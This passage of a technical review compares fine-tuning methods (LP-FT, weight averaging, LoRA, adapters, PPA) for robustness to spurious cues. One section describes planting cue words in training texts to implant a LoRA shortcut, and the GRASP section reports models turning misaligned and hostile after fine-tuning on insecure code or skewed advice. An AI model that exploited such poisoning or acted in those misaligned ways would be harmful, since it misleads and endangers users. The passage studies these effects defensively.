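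Trivedi and Koutra used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how much fine-tuning changed the pretrained features. CKA is a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of features match up to rotation and overall scale. The CKA between the pretrained and fine-tuned features was 0.99 on Living-17 and 0.92 on DomainNet for LP-FT, and 0.78 and 0.61 for FT.

Batch normalization rescales each feature by its mean and variance. During training, the layer computes these from the current batch and also keeps running averages for use at test time. The running averages update with every batch, however small the learning rate, so the features can shift even when the weights don't change. Fine-tuning with a learning rate of zero reveals this problem, because any change in the features must then come from the batch normalization layers. Standard ResNets use batch normalization, while ViTs and ConvNeXts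 use layer normalization, which keeps no running averages.

The difference in learning rates also complicates comparisons with FT. On DomainNet's shifted images, Trivedi and Koutra got 79.9% with LP-FT and 45.2% with FT. But FT also reached only 76.1% on new sketches, well below the probe's 89.1%, so its high learning rate may have damaged the network regardless of which head it started from. On two shifts from CIFAR-10, where FT used a rate of $10^{-5}$, FT averaged 87.5% and LP-FT 86.8%. In the original LP-FT experiments, LP-FT was almost five points ahead on the same two shifts.

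### The dominoes experiment

Trivedi and Koutra also tested how each method responds to a shortcut. They joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten MNIST digit in a single image. The photograph determines the label, but each of the ten classes has its own digit. Birds, for example, go with the digit 2. The digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training examples. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with MoCo-v2 and averaged the results over three seeds.

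The table gives accuracy on two test sets whose photographs come from STL, a different collection. The digits still match the label in one set, and the pairing is random in the other. The drops are calculated from unrounded accuracies.

| Digit matches label in training | Method | Matching digits | Random digits | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | LP | 91.6% | 79.1% | 12.5 |
| | FT | 98.1% | 60.2% | 37.9 |
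| | LP-FT | 97.9% | 84.2% | 13.7 |
| 99% | LP | 93.9% | 78.6% | 15.2 |
| | FT | 99.3% | 36.3% | 63.0 |
| | LP-FT | 94.8% | 78.1% | 16.7 |
| 100% | LP | 95.1% | 77.0% | 18.1 |
| | FT | 97.9% | 27.0% | 70.9 |
| | LP-FT | 95.9% | 75.5% | 20.5 |

FT relied on the digit far more than the other two methods, but it still did better than the same network trained from random weights. With random digits, that network scored 18.2% at the 95% setting and 10.6%, about chance, at 100%.

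The accuracies with random digits average over all the pairings, about nine in ten of which are mismatched, so they are not WGAs. The change of photograph collection also accounts for part of the lost accuracy. The drop is a better measure of reliance on the digit, because both test sets use STL photographs.

LP-FT beat LP only at 95%, where it led by 5.1 points. Even there, its drop was slightly larger than LP's, so fine-tuning from the probe seems to have made the network better at recognizing the photographs without making it rely less on the digit. At 99%, the two methods were half a point apart, too little to interpret with three seeds. At 100%, LP-FT was 1.5 points behind.

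This case favors LP-FT because the probe was already good. It kept 77.0% accuracy with random digits even when no training example had contradicted the digit. On Waterbirds, probes on the ViT-B/16 versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2 fell to a WGA of 25% or less in the equivalent test. ImageNet features presumably represent photographed objects much more strongly than handwritten digits, whereas backgrounds are a large part of ordinary photographs.

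Trivedi and Koutra tested a single backbone size, so the experiment can't show whether larger models gain more from LP-FT than from FT.

### How a shortcut in the probe carries over

The advantage of LP-FT probably disappears at higher correlations because there are too few counterexamples to improve on the probe. The gradient shows why. With two classes, a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, features $z$ and a head score $s = w^\top z + b$, the logistic loss has the gradient

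$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = -\frac{y\,w}{1+e^{ys}}.$$

Every example therefore moves the features along $w$, the direction the probe already uses. Training doesn't push the features in directions the probe gives no weight until the head changes, which happens slowly at a small learning rate.

The size of the push depends on how wrong the prediction is. Suppose the probe relies on the cue, so that $ys = 3$ when the cue matches the label and $ys = -3$ for counterexamples. Each example's weight, $1/(1+e^{ys})$, is then 0.047 if it matches and 0.953 if it is a counterexample. In 100 examples at 95% correlation, the 95 matching examples have a combined weight of 4.5 and the 5 counterexamples have 4.8. At 99% the combined weights are 4.7 and 0.95, and at 100% there are no counterexamples.

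The backbone can correct a counterexample by strengthening the core feature's response along $w$ or by weakening the cue's response. For a matching example, strengthening the cue's response works just as well as strengthening the core feature's. So at 95% there is substantial pressure to use the core feature, but at 100% any such pressure comes only from the matching examples. The numbers are only illustrative, since the dominoes probe made far fewer errors of this kind. Trivedi and Koutra argue similarly, in words, that if the probe has reached a low loss using simple features, the gradients may never reach the directions that contain the complex ones.

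Measurements by Zaazou and Thomas fit this account. They placed the same birds on land and on water, then measured how sensitive the features were to the background by dividing the distance between the two average feature vectors by the spread of the features. On Waterbirds with 100% correlation, LP-FT started from a probe that used the background and raised this sensitivity from 30.4 to 38.5 for CLIP and from 36.8 to 45.1 for SigLIP 2.

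Trivedi and Koutra therefore tried to improve the probe. One variant perturbs each stored feature vector in the direction that most changes the prediction, and penalizes the change. Another trains on features perturbed to make the prediction as uncertain as possible, and a third averages several sparse heads. None of them needs group labels. On the dominoes, they raised accuracy with random digits by at least two points over ordinary LP-FT. Moving the uncertainty-based perturbation from the probe to fine-tuning lowered accuracy by up to four points, as one would expect if the starting head matters most.

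The benefits were less consistent on ordinary datasets. The best variant raised average accuracy on the two CIFAR-10 shifts from 86.8% to 89.0%, but on Living-17 no variant made a meaningful improvement. Trivedi and Koutra did not test the variants on a benchmark with groups.

### LP-FT on group benchmarks

Zaazou and Thomas report recent WGA figures for LP-FT on Waterbirds and on a task that classifies people as men or women. The cue in the second task is the scene, with most men pasted onto construction sites and most women into kitchens. A larger CLIP model assigned this task's labels, so some may be wrong.

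| Task and backbone | LP, 95% correlation | LP-FT, 95% | LP, 100% correlation | LP-FT, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.6% | 72.6% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 67.4% | 70.3% | 21.9% | 19.4% |
| Waterbirds, CLIP ConvNeXt | 57.1% | 73.9% | 31.3% | 18.7% |
| People, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 23.4% | 54.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| People, SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 32.3% | 41.2% | 9.3% | 6.2% |

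LP-FT's WGA was 3 to 31 points higher than LP's in all five comparisons at 95% correlation, but lower in all five at 100%. This matches the pattern on the dominoes, though here the measure is WGA. Zaazou and Thomas did not run ordinary FT, so the gains at 95% might come from fine-tuning itself rather than from probing first.

Kumar, Shen and colleagues did run both on Waterbirds, with CLIP ViT-B/16. They call their measure out-of-distribution accuracy but compare it directly with Ghosal and colleagues' WGA of 89.3%, so it is almost certainly WGA too. Their linear probe scored 60.4%.

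| Optimizer | FT | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 62.5% | 67.3% |
| AdamW | 71.9% | 68.2% |
| SGD with the first layer frozen | 73.7% | 75.9% |

Probing first, then fine-tuning (LP-FT) did better than fine-tuning alone (FT) with SGD and worse with AdamW. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since the 90% confidence interval for FT with SGD was plus or minus 5 points over three runs. Test accuracy under LP-FT was unstable early in training, so Kumar, Shen and colleagues used the final weights for LP-FT on Waterbirds instead of stopping early, as they did elsewhere. On this evidence, LP-FT has no dependable advantage over well-tuned FT on rare groups.

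The same caution applies to average accuracy under shift. With SGD, LP-FT raised the mean over five datasets, including Waterbirds, from FT's 67.9% to 75.0%. With AdamW, FT scored 76.0% and LP-FT 75.7%. Practitioners who already use AdamW may therefore gain little from probing first.

### Freezing the embedding layer

The frozen first layer in these experiments is the embedding layer, which turns each patch of the image into a vector. Freezing it can matter even though it has only about 0.7% of the parameters of a ViT-B/16. Kumar, Shen and colleagues had noticed that in ViTs and ConvNeXts its gradients were much larger at the start of fine-tuning than those of the other pretrained layers, about five times as large in CLIP ViT-B/16. With SGD, a learning rate that suits the rest of the network therefore changes the embedding layer too much. AdamW avoids this because its steps depend much less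 on the size of the gradients.

They compared the options on seven backbones and chose the learning rate by validation accuracy on data like the training data. These are the Waterbirds results.

| Backbone | SGD | AdamW | SGD, frozen embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 62.5% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 65.0% | 85.2% | 84.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | 77.4% | 81.6% | 82.4% |
| DINO ViT-B/16, ImageNet without labels | 56.1% | 61.2% | 67.9% |
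| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21k | 80.2% | 89.8% | 86.9% |
| BiT ResNet-50, ImageNet-21k | 76.5% | 74.8% | 75.5% |
| BiT ResNet-101, ImageNet-21k | 76.9% | 79.4% | 77.3% |

Freezing the embedding layer raised the score by 5 to 20 points for the ViTs and the ConvNeXt, but made almost no difference for the older BiT networks. Accuracy on data like the training data hardly changed (from 97.2% to 97.8% for CLIP ViT-B/16), so ordinary validation would have shown little sign of the improvement on rare groups.

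The gain from a larger model also depended on how it was fine-tuned. Going from CLIP ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 added 2.5 points with SGD, 13.3 with AdamW and 11.0 with a frozen embedding layer. Someone who had tried only SGD would have concluded that the larger model barely helps. The comparison includes only two CLIP sizes, and the larger model also uses smaller patches, so the gain may not be due to size alone. Kumar, Shen and colleagues ran LP and LP-FT only on ViT-B/16, so the experiment can't show whether FT gains more from size than LP does. But it does show that researchers comparing how methods scale could mistake the effect of a poor optimizer for a property of the method.

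The large gradients seem to come from the optimizer used in pretraining. Kumar, Shen and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet-50 design with SGD and with AdamW, and only the AdamW version had unusually large gradients in its first layers. After fine-tuning on Waterbirds, the AdamW-pretrained version scored 56.9% with SGD, 60.9% with SGD and frozen first layers, and 65.6% with AdamW. The SGD-pretrained version scored between 63.4% and 66.4% with all three methods.

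Freezing the embedding layer adds little when the optimizer is AdamW. The average over all models and datasets was 76.5% with freezing and 76.0% without. The main reason to prefer SGD with a frozen embedding layer is that it uses less memory. Fine-tuning CLIP ViT-L/14 took 7.1 GB with AdamW and 6.1 GB with SGD. Dropping momentum, the running average of past gradients that SGD normally uses, cut this to 4.8 GB. It also raised CLIP ViT-B/16's Waterbirds score to 80.4% but lowered the ImageNet-21k ViT's to 76.6%.

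### Tuning selected layers

Freezing more of the network does not always raise WGA. On CLIP ViT-B/16, SGD scored 62.5% with nothing frozen and 73.7% with the embedding layer frozen, but a linear probe, which freezes everything except the head, scored 60.4%. Which layers change therefore matters more than how many parameters change.

Kumar, Shen and colleagues also varied how many layers they froze in ConvNeXt-B. Freezing only the first convolution, 0.007% of the parameters, raised the Waterbirds score from 80.2% to 84.7%. Freezing the first stage as well, about 0.5% of the parameters in all, raised it to 86.9%. They did not freeze larger parts of the network, so the best cut-off could be anywhere from the end of the first stage to the head.

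Gradual unfreezing starts by training the head and unfreezes the other layers as training goes on. It resembles LP-FT with many small stages. On CLIP ViT-B/16, it scored 69.1% on Waterbirds, above SGD but below AdamW. Its average accuracy over the five shifts was 76.2%, about the same as AdamW's. It needed a special schedule in which the learning rate began about 42 times as high as it ended, and without that schedule it did no better than ordinary FT.

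### Averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Another approach lets fine-tuning change everything and then undoes part of the change. WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning, takes a weighted average of each weight before and after:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Here $\theta$ includes both the head and the backbone. The method suits models such as CLIP, because their text features provide a working zero-shot head before fine-tuning. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original. One can also try several values of $\alpha$ without retraining.

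*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced the method and reported that it raised accuracy under distribution shift by 4 to 6 points over earlier work, while keeping or improving the fine-tuned CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy. These are average accuracies, so they don't show what happens to rare groups.

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) offers an explanation for why averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned models can help. If the two models rely on different spurious cues, they make different errors when those cues stop predicting the label, and averaging can dilute each cue while keeping the core features. In the paper's illustration, the pretrained model has learned two core and four spurious features, and the fine-tuned model has learned one core and six spurious features. By this reasoning, averaging should help less when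 both models rely on the same cue, as they may on Waterbirds.

Zaazou and Thomas averaged zero-shot and LP-FT weights equally ($\alpha = 0.5$). These are the WGAs for the two ViT-B/16 models.

| Task and backbone | Zero-shot | LP-FT, 95% correlation | Averaged, 95% | LP-FT, 100% correlation | Averaged, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 51.3% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 23.8% | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP 2 | 50.9% | 70.3% | 67.3% | 19.4% | 21.7% |
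| People, CLIP | 48.3% | 54.2% | 57.4% | 4.9% | 32.7% |
| People, SigLIP 2 | 64.2% | 41.2% | 53.2% | 6.2% | 36.1% |

On Waterbirds, averaging lowered WGA at 95% correlation and recovered almost nothing at 100%, whereas on the people task it recovered about 30 points at 100%. A shared cue may explain part of this difference, since SigLIP 2's zero-shot WGA is only 7 points below its average accuracy on people, compared with 22 on Waterbirds. But CLIP's zero-shot gap is 23 points on both tasks, so a shared cue can't be the full explanation. At 100% correlation, where no training example contradicts the cue, the unmodified zero-shot model had the highest WGA in every row, so leaving such a model alone can be better than adapting it with any of these methods.

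*StarFT* (2025) fine-tunes a zero-shot model on ImageNet with an added loss term aimed at spurious cues. On Waterbirds, which the model was not trained on, the gap between average accuracy and WGA fell from 61.2 points to 49.9. That is still a very large gap, and the experiment did not test how the method performs when fine-tuning on data with a strong shortcut.

*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) also found that the benefit of weight averaging depends on the dataset. On CelebA and CIFAR-10.02, a collection with shifts between image sources, averaging gave a better trade-off between WGA and average accuracy than either zero-shot classification or a linear probe, but it did not do so on every dataset. The paper's own method trains a small added network on CLIP's frozen features. It was the only method tested that consistently had a higher WGA than every weight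 average.

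## Training a small set of added parameters

Contrastive adapters are a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). Whether training so few parameters keeps worst-group accuracy (WGA) high depends on how much a model has to change to learn a shortcut.

### How LoRA, adapters and prompt tuning work

With LoRA's low-rank product $BA$ added to a frozen $p \times q$ weight matrix $M_0$, a layer's output for an input $x$ becomes

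$$(M_0 + BA)\,x = M_0x + B(Ax).$$

$A$ turns the $q$ numbers in $x$ into $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those into a change in the output. LoRA therefore trains $r(p+q)$ parameters instead of $pq$. Some attention matrices in the language model Llama 3 8B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. For each of these matrices, LoRA trains 8,192 parameters at rank 1 (0.05% of the full number) and 524,288 at rank 64 (3.1%). After training, one can add $BA$ to $M_0$, so the adapted model takes no more compute to run than the original.

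An adapter is a small network placed inside or after a frozen one. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, place one after CLIP's image encoder and another after its text encoder. Each has two layers with a narrow middle:

$$\tilde z = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 z),$$

where $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. For a CLIP ResNet-50 with 1,024 features and a middle layer of 128, each adapter has 262,144 weights. Because these adapters come after the encoders, one can store the frozen features once, as in linear probing.

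Prompt tuning instead changes the texts that CLIP compares with an image, replacing the words before the class name with trainable vectors the same size as word embeddings. Zhu and colleagues use 16 vectors per prompt, which makes 8,192 parameters if each vector has 512 numbers. This is far fewer than in an adapter, but training is slower because every step requires forward and backward passes through the text encoder.

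### Why a small update might not be safe

LoRA leaves the layer's output for $x$ unchanged by training if $Ax = 0$. At rank 64, this holds for at least 4,032 of the 4,096 input directions in the example above. If full fine-tuning (FT) causes harm by overwriting good features, LoRA should cause less harm.

The objection is that a shortcut may need only one direction. Suppose a frozen model scores the sentiment of film reviews between –5 and 5, and one of its features is 1 when the review contains a date and 0 otherwise. A rank-one update can add 10 times that feature to the score. Every review with a date then gets a positive score, and the other scores stay the same. The model now misclassifies every negative review that contains a date, even though the update overwrites none of the pretrained features. Rank limits the number of directions in an update but not its size, so a low-rank update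 can still make a shortcut outweigh the core features.

### What a single planted word can do

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, tested the objection by planting dates, country names or HTML tags in the training texts of one class. They fine-tuned language models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters using LoRA at ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64. Their four datasets were IMDB film reviews (two classes), financial news (three), the multiple-choice questions of CommonSenseQA (five) and short biographies sorted by occupation (28).

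In the clearest experiment, Mateos Salles and colleagues used a rank of 64 and planted one date in every training text of one class. They then planted a date in all 25,000 test reviews. The model predicted class 0 for 24,686 of them when the training dates were in class 0 texts, and class 1 for 24,488 when they were in class 1 texts. A model trained without planted dates split the reviews 14,003 to 10,997.

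The IMDB test set has 12,500 reviews of each class, so these counts imply that at most 314 of the 12,500 reviews with a misleading date were classified correctly in the first case and 512 in the second. WGA was therefore at most 2.5% and 4.1%. But no training text contradicted the date, and linear probes and LP-FT also did very badly on Waterbirds when no training image contradicted the background. The result shows that LoRA doesn't prevent failure in that situation, but it doesn't show that LoRA is worse than other methods.

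Cleaning the data removes such cues only partly. In one test, paraphrasing the training texts with a language model cut the success rate of this manipulation from 50.1% to 18.8%. Paraphrasing removed most punctuation and markup but often left dates and names. Searching for individual words that predict the label can also miss a date cue, because different texts usually contained different dates.

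### What the rank changes

For their other experiments, Mateos Salles and colleagues compared accuracy on a clean test set with accuracy on a copy that had words planted in the same class and in the same proportion as in training. They report the gap in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each class. If a share $s$ of one class's texts contains the cue and there are $K$ classes, the gap in points should be about

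$$100\cdot\frac{s}{K}\,\left(R_{\text{cue}} - R_{\text{no cue}}\right),$$

where $R$ is the fraction of those texts that the model assigns to the right class, with and without the cue. In the main experiments $s$ was one half, so the gap could not exceed 25 points on IMDB or about 10 on CommonSenseQA.

A small gap on this measure is weak evidence that an accurate model is robust, because the cue always agrees with the label. A model that already recognizes 96% of the class without a date can gain at most 4 percentage points on the texts that have one, which makes a gap of at most one point. The gap would be just as small even if a date on the wrong class overrode everything else in the review.

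The table shows the gaps on IMDB. The cue in the LoRA runs was heavy, with planted dates amounting to 10% of the words in half of one class's reviews.

| Model | Parameters | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | FT, cue strength not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed-xs | 22 million | 20.14 | 6.97 | 4.61 |
| OpenELM-270M | 270 million | 18.51 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| Arctic-embed-l | 335 million | 11.61 | 4.02 | 4.31 |
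| OpenELM-3B | 3 billion | 8.64 | 1.19 | 14.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 1.38 | 1.10 | 6.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 0.95 | 0.85 | – |

With the heavy cue, a higher rank reduced the gap for all six models. Much of this reduction seems to depend on training time. The 22-million-parameter model trained for only 500 steps. At rank 1, training it for 5,000 steps reduced the gap from 20.14 to 6.95, and 30,000 steps reduced it to 5.27, compared with 4.34 at rank 64. The pattern was weaker on the other datasets. On financial news, the gap for the smallest model rose from 0 at rank 1 to 5.89 at rank 64, and on CommonSenseQA, the gap for OpenELM-3B rose from 4.60 to 8.76.

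When the cue was faint (a single word planted in half of the class's texts), a higher rank tended to increase reliance on it. For the 335-million-parameter model on IMDB, raising the rank from 1 to 64 increased the gap from 0.67 to 3.00 with country names and from 0.74 to 2.84 with HTML tags, but reduced it from 4.21 to 3.62 with dates.

*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026) explains the reversal by saying that the shortcut and the real task compete for the limited rank of the update. The planted word has nearly the same effect in every text, so one direction is enough to represent it, while the real task needs several. The paper argues that when the cue is faint, learning the shortcut alone nearly minimizes the training loss, so a higher rank only strengthens the shortcut. When the cue is heavy, it argues, the model learns the shortcut early and uses the additional rank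 for the task.

This explanation doesn't fit the main experiments well. In both settings, half of the class's texts had no planted word, so the shortcut left the same number of texts unexplained. The settings differed only in how many planted words each affected text contained. Slow learning at rank 1 may be a simpler explanation. After 500 steps, a rank-1 update may not yet have learned a faint cue, and it may have learned a heavy one but little of the task. The longer runs are consistent with this, though they covered only the heavy cue.

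### Larger models and full fine-tuning

The gaps in the table mostly shrink as the models grow, but this doesn't necessarily mean that larger models rely on the cue less. They are probably also better at the task, so there are fewer errors for the cue to correct. In a separate run on IMDB with heavy dates, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters had a gap of 12.3 points. By the formula above, adding dates to a review of the affected class raised the model's chance of classifying it correctly by about 49 points. This is only one run at one setting, but it shows that billions of parameters are not enough to keep a model from relying on the cue.

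Mateos Salles and colleagues ran full fine-tuning only on IMDB. If they used the heavy cue, full fine-tuning had gaps similar to those of rank-64 LoRA in the two Arctic models and OpenELM-270M, and much larger gaps in the two models with 3 billion parameters. We can't treat this as a like-for-like comparison without knowing the cue's strength, but it doesn't support the idea that LoRA is especially vulnerable, which the paper's title might suggest. A fair test would match the data, the tuning and the random seeds.

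DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, gave similar results. On IMDB with the heavy cue, its gap for the smallest model fell from 14.34 at rank 1 to 6.18 at rank 64.

### The same test with patches on images

The thesis extends the experiment to images. Mateos Salles adapted the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32 to CIFAR-10 after adding a patch unique to each class to some or all of the training images in one, five or all ten classes. The table compares LoRA with a linear probe by the accuracy gap between test images with and without patches.

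| Classes with a patch | Share of their images patched | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| | 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Five | 75% | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 27.9 |
| Ten | 75% | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| | 100% | 77.2 | 87.8 | 16.7 |

When every training image of one class had a patch, LoRA reached the largest gap possible, with the adapted model recognizing essentially all images of that class with the patch and none without it. The probe lost much less accuracy without the patch, presumably because it could only reweight features that already described the objects. This resembles the dominoes experiment, in which FT relied on the digit far more than a probe did. Although LoRA changes far fewer parameters than FT, its result here was not close to the probe's.

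At 75% the gaps were small for both methods, though slightly larger for the probe. Mateos Salles concludes that the encoder is fairly robust below 100%. But CLIP features already separate most CIFAR-10 images, so a patch that agrees with the label can correct only the few remaining mistakes. Putting patches on images of the wrong class would have been more informative. Rank had no consistent effect on the image gaps.

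When LoRA adapted the whole of CLIP and trained it to match each image with a caption naming its class, however, the gap stayed mostly below a tenth of a point. This held even when every training image of the affected class had a patch. Mateos Salles attributes this to CLIP's contrastive loss, which rewards an image's similarity to its own caption and penalizes its similarity to the others. The argument is that, because the caption doesn't mention the patch, using the patch would make the image less similar to its caption.

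That argument is doubtful, because the model could lower the same loss by using the patch to move images *towards* the right caption. The captions may instead have given the model a working classifier before training began. Starting with a working classifier is also why LP-FT changes features so little. The low learning rate of $10^{-5}$ may have helped too. The thesis doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

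### Finding a shortcut in the update and removing it

If a shortcut really occupies one direction of a LoRA update, it may be possible to find it there without group labels. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, base a method called GRASP on this idea. They first fine-tune the model with ordinary LoRA. For each adapted matrix, they compute the leading singular vectors $u$ and $v$ of the update, which define the rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ closest to it in direction. They then discard the update and train a new one from the start. At every step they remove the component along $uv^\top$ from the gradient $G$:

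$$G \leftarrow G - (u^\top G v)\,uv^\top.$$

This prevents new reliance on that direction but leaves alone whatever the pretrained model already used it for.

The method assumes that the leading direction is the shortcut and not the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the two match closely if the shortcut pushes every example in the same direction, if that push is strong, and if the task is spread over many directions:

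$$|u^\top u_S|\,|v^\top v_S| \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{2}{\rho\sqrt{m}} - \varepsilon.$$

Here $u_S$ and $v_S$ are the true directions of the shortcut, $\rho$ is the shortcut's average strength in the gradient divided by the task's, and $m$ is the number of directions the task occupies. The error term $\varepsilon$ comes from variation between examples and goes to zero as the number of examples grows. If the shortcut is ten times as strong as the task and the task occupies 25 directions, the bound is about 0.96 with many examples. If they are equally strong and the task occupies one direction, the bound is $-1$, which gives no information.

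The second case may be closer to the standard group benchmarks. Telling waterbirds from landbirds is a single distinction, and under Ye and colleagues' theory, training on Waterbirds should favor the bird over the background. The leading direction might then represent the bird, in which case GRASP would remove the core feature. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the direction before removing it.

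GRASP was tested on unwanted behavior that spreads from a narrow fine-tuning task to unrelated questions. When a 32-billion-parameter coding model was fine-tuned on insecure code with ordinary LoRA, 59.1% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile, or 4.0% once incoherent answers were excluded. With GRASP, both figures were zero, and the model's score on the insecure-code task fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%.

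GRASP was less effective on a dataset of human writing. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from posts classified as right-leaning. Ordinary LoRA raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while GRASP limited the rise to 0.397. These experiments support the idea that a cue shared by nearly all the training examples can dominate a LoRA update. However, they don't measure WGA or involve a cue that predicts one label over another, so it is still unclear whether GRASP helps rare groups.

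### Removing the cue at test time

Reliance on a cue can also be measured by removing the cue and counting how many predictions change. Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) did this with FT, LoRA and prompting in *FiLoRA*. Their tasks were identifying a film's genre from its poster and plot, and recognizing emotions in recordings of actors. The cues included poster colors and low-level properties of the voice. The main models had 7 billion parameters.

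All three methods were unstable. Many predictions changed when Chung and colleagues removed the cues, and accuracy fell sharply even when they suppressed the cues only mildly. They plot the results but don't list the values, so small differences between LoRA and FT are hard to judge. But LoRA lacked the stability one would expect if a small update prevented reliance on shortcuts.

Their own method, FiLoRA, was more stable. It trains several LoRA updates side by side, one for each kind of evidence, such as plot, visual appearance or sound. A written instruction $I$, for example to ignore the poster's appearance, sets a gate $s_k(I)$ between 0 and 1 for each update:

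$$M = M_0 + \sum_k s_k(I)\,B_kA_k.$$

Chung and colleagues train the gates with the true label under some instructions and, under others, with a label that a separate model predicted from the cues alone. With an instruction to focus on core evidence, the predictions were 2.6 times as sensitive to the gates for core evidence as to those for spurious evidence. The ratio was 1.1 with a neutral instruction and 0.45 with an instruction to ignore core evidence.

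FiLoRA has an advantage over the ordinary methods because it uses labels that someone must create after naming the likely cues. The stability measure counts agreement between two predictions, whether or not they are correct, so a model that always predicted the same genre would be perfectly stable. The comparison is therefore more useful as evidence about ordinary LoRA than as proof that FiLoRA would have a high WGA.

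### Adapters trained to ignore the cue

The zero-shot mistakes of models that pair images with text also provide information about rare groups. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* uses these mistakes in place of group labels. CLIP first classifies the training images zero-shot, and within each class, the images it misclassifies are more likely to have a misleading background. The method then trains an adapter on CLIP's frozen features with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart. Pairing a correctly classified waterbird with a misclassified one favors features common to both, which should be those of the bird. At test time, CLIP compares the adapted features with its text features as usual.

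Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), the method of Zhu and colleagues, looks for the rare groups by making a classifier worse on purpose. It has three steps.

1. Project. Let the rows of $Z$ be the text features of the class names. Multiplying the image features by $\Pi = I - Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z$ removes the directions that name the classes. A linear classifier trained on what remains has to rely more on the background. The training images it gets wrong form a "pseudo-group" within each class.
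2. Probe. A linear head on the original features learns to predict the pseudo-group. During training, each pseudo-group's score gets an offset of $\tau\ln\hat\beta_g$, where $\hat\beta_g$ is its share of the data and $\tau$ is about 1.
3. Aggregate. Adding the weight vectors of the two pseudo-groups in each class gives an ordinary linear classifier.

The offset corrects for group size. With the true Waterbirds groups and $\tau = 1$, landbirds on land would get an offset 4.1 higher than waterbirds on land. To fit the training data, the head must make up the difference by scoring the rare group higher, and it still does so at test time, when the offset is removed.

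On the Waterbirds training set with a CLIP ResNet-50, the deliberately biased classifier identified 80.4% of the worst group, waterbirds on land, which matches 45 of the 56 examples. Using zero-shot mistakes, as contrastive adapters do, identified 46.4%.

Zhu and colleagues also claim that PPA minimizes the average error over groups. Their proof has a gap, so the support for PPA comes from its experimental results. The optimal rule adds up the ratios $P(g \mid x)/P(g)$ for the groups in each class, whereas PPA adds up their logarithms. If the ratios are 10 and 0.01 for one class and 2 and 2 for the other, the optimal rule picks the first class and PPA picks the second.

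The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) for several combinations of training method and the part of the model that is trained. In the version of MetaShift used here, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the cue is whether the background is indoor or outdoor.

| Trained part and method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | MetaShift, ResNet-50 | MetaShift, ViT-L/14 |
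|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, ERM | 7.9% | 65.9% | 11.9% | 28.3% | 75.4% | 84.6% |
| Prompt, ERM | 61.7% | 74.0% | 35.0% | 26.7% | 75.4% | 91.9% |
| Adapter, ERM | 61.4% | 79.3% | 60.6% | 54.4% | 84.6% | 90.6% |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7% | 86.9% | 90.0% | 84.6% | 77.9% | 91.3% |
| Linear probe, PPA | 84.3% | 87.2% | 91.1% | 90.4% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Prompt, PPA | 83.0% | 87.4% | 90.0% | 85.6% | 89.0% | 93.7% |
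| Adapter, PPA | 78.2% | 83.3% | 91.5% | 88.3% | 87.7% | 92.3% |

With ERM, adapters had a higher WGA than plain probes in all six columns, and prompts did in four. With PPA, the plain linear head matched or beat the larger modules in most columns. Zhu and colleagues also fully fine-tuned the ResNet-50, presumably with the PPA loss, and reached 83.7% on Waterbirds, 91.8% on CelebA and 89.5% on MetaShift, within 1.3 points of the linear head on each. Once the training method accounts for the rare groups, the choice of parameters to train seems to matter much less, at least on this backbone.

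Most of PPA's improvement comes from the offset. On Waterbirds, the offset alone gave a WGA of 81.6%, and adding the projection raised it to 84.3%. The projection mattered more on CelebA, where it raised WGA from 70.0% to 91.1%. Using true group labels instead of pseudo-groups gave 86.8% on Waterbirds and 91.5% on CelebA, so finding the groups more accurately would add little.

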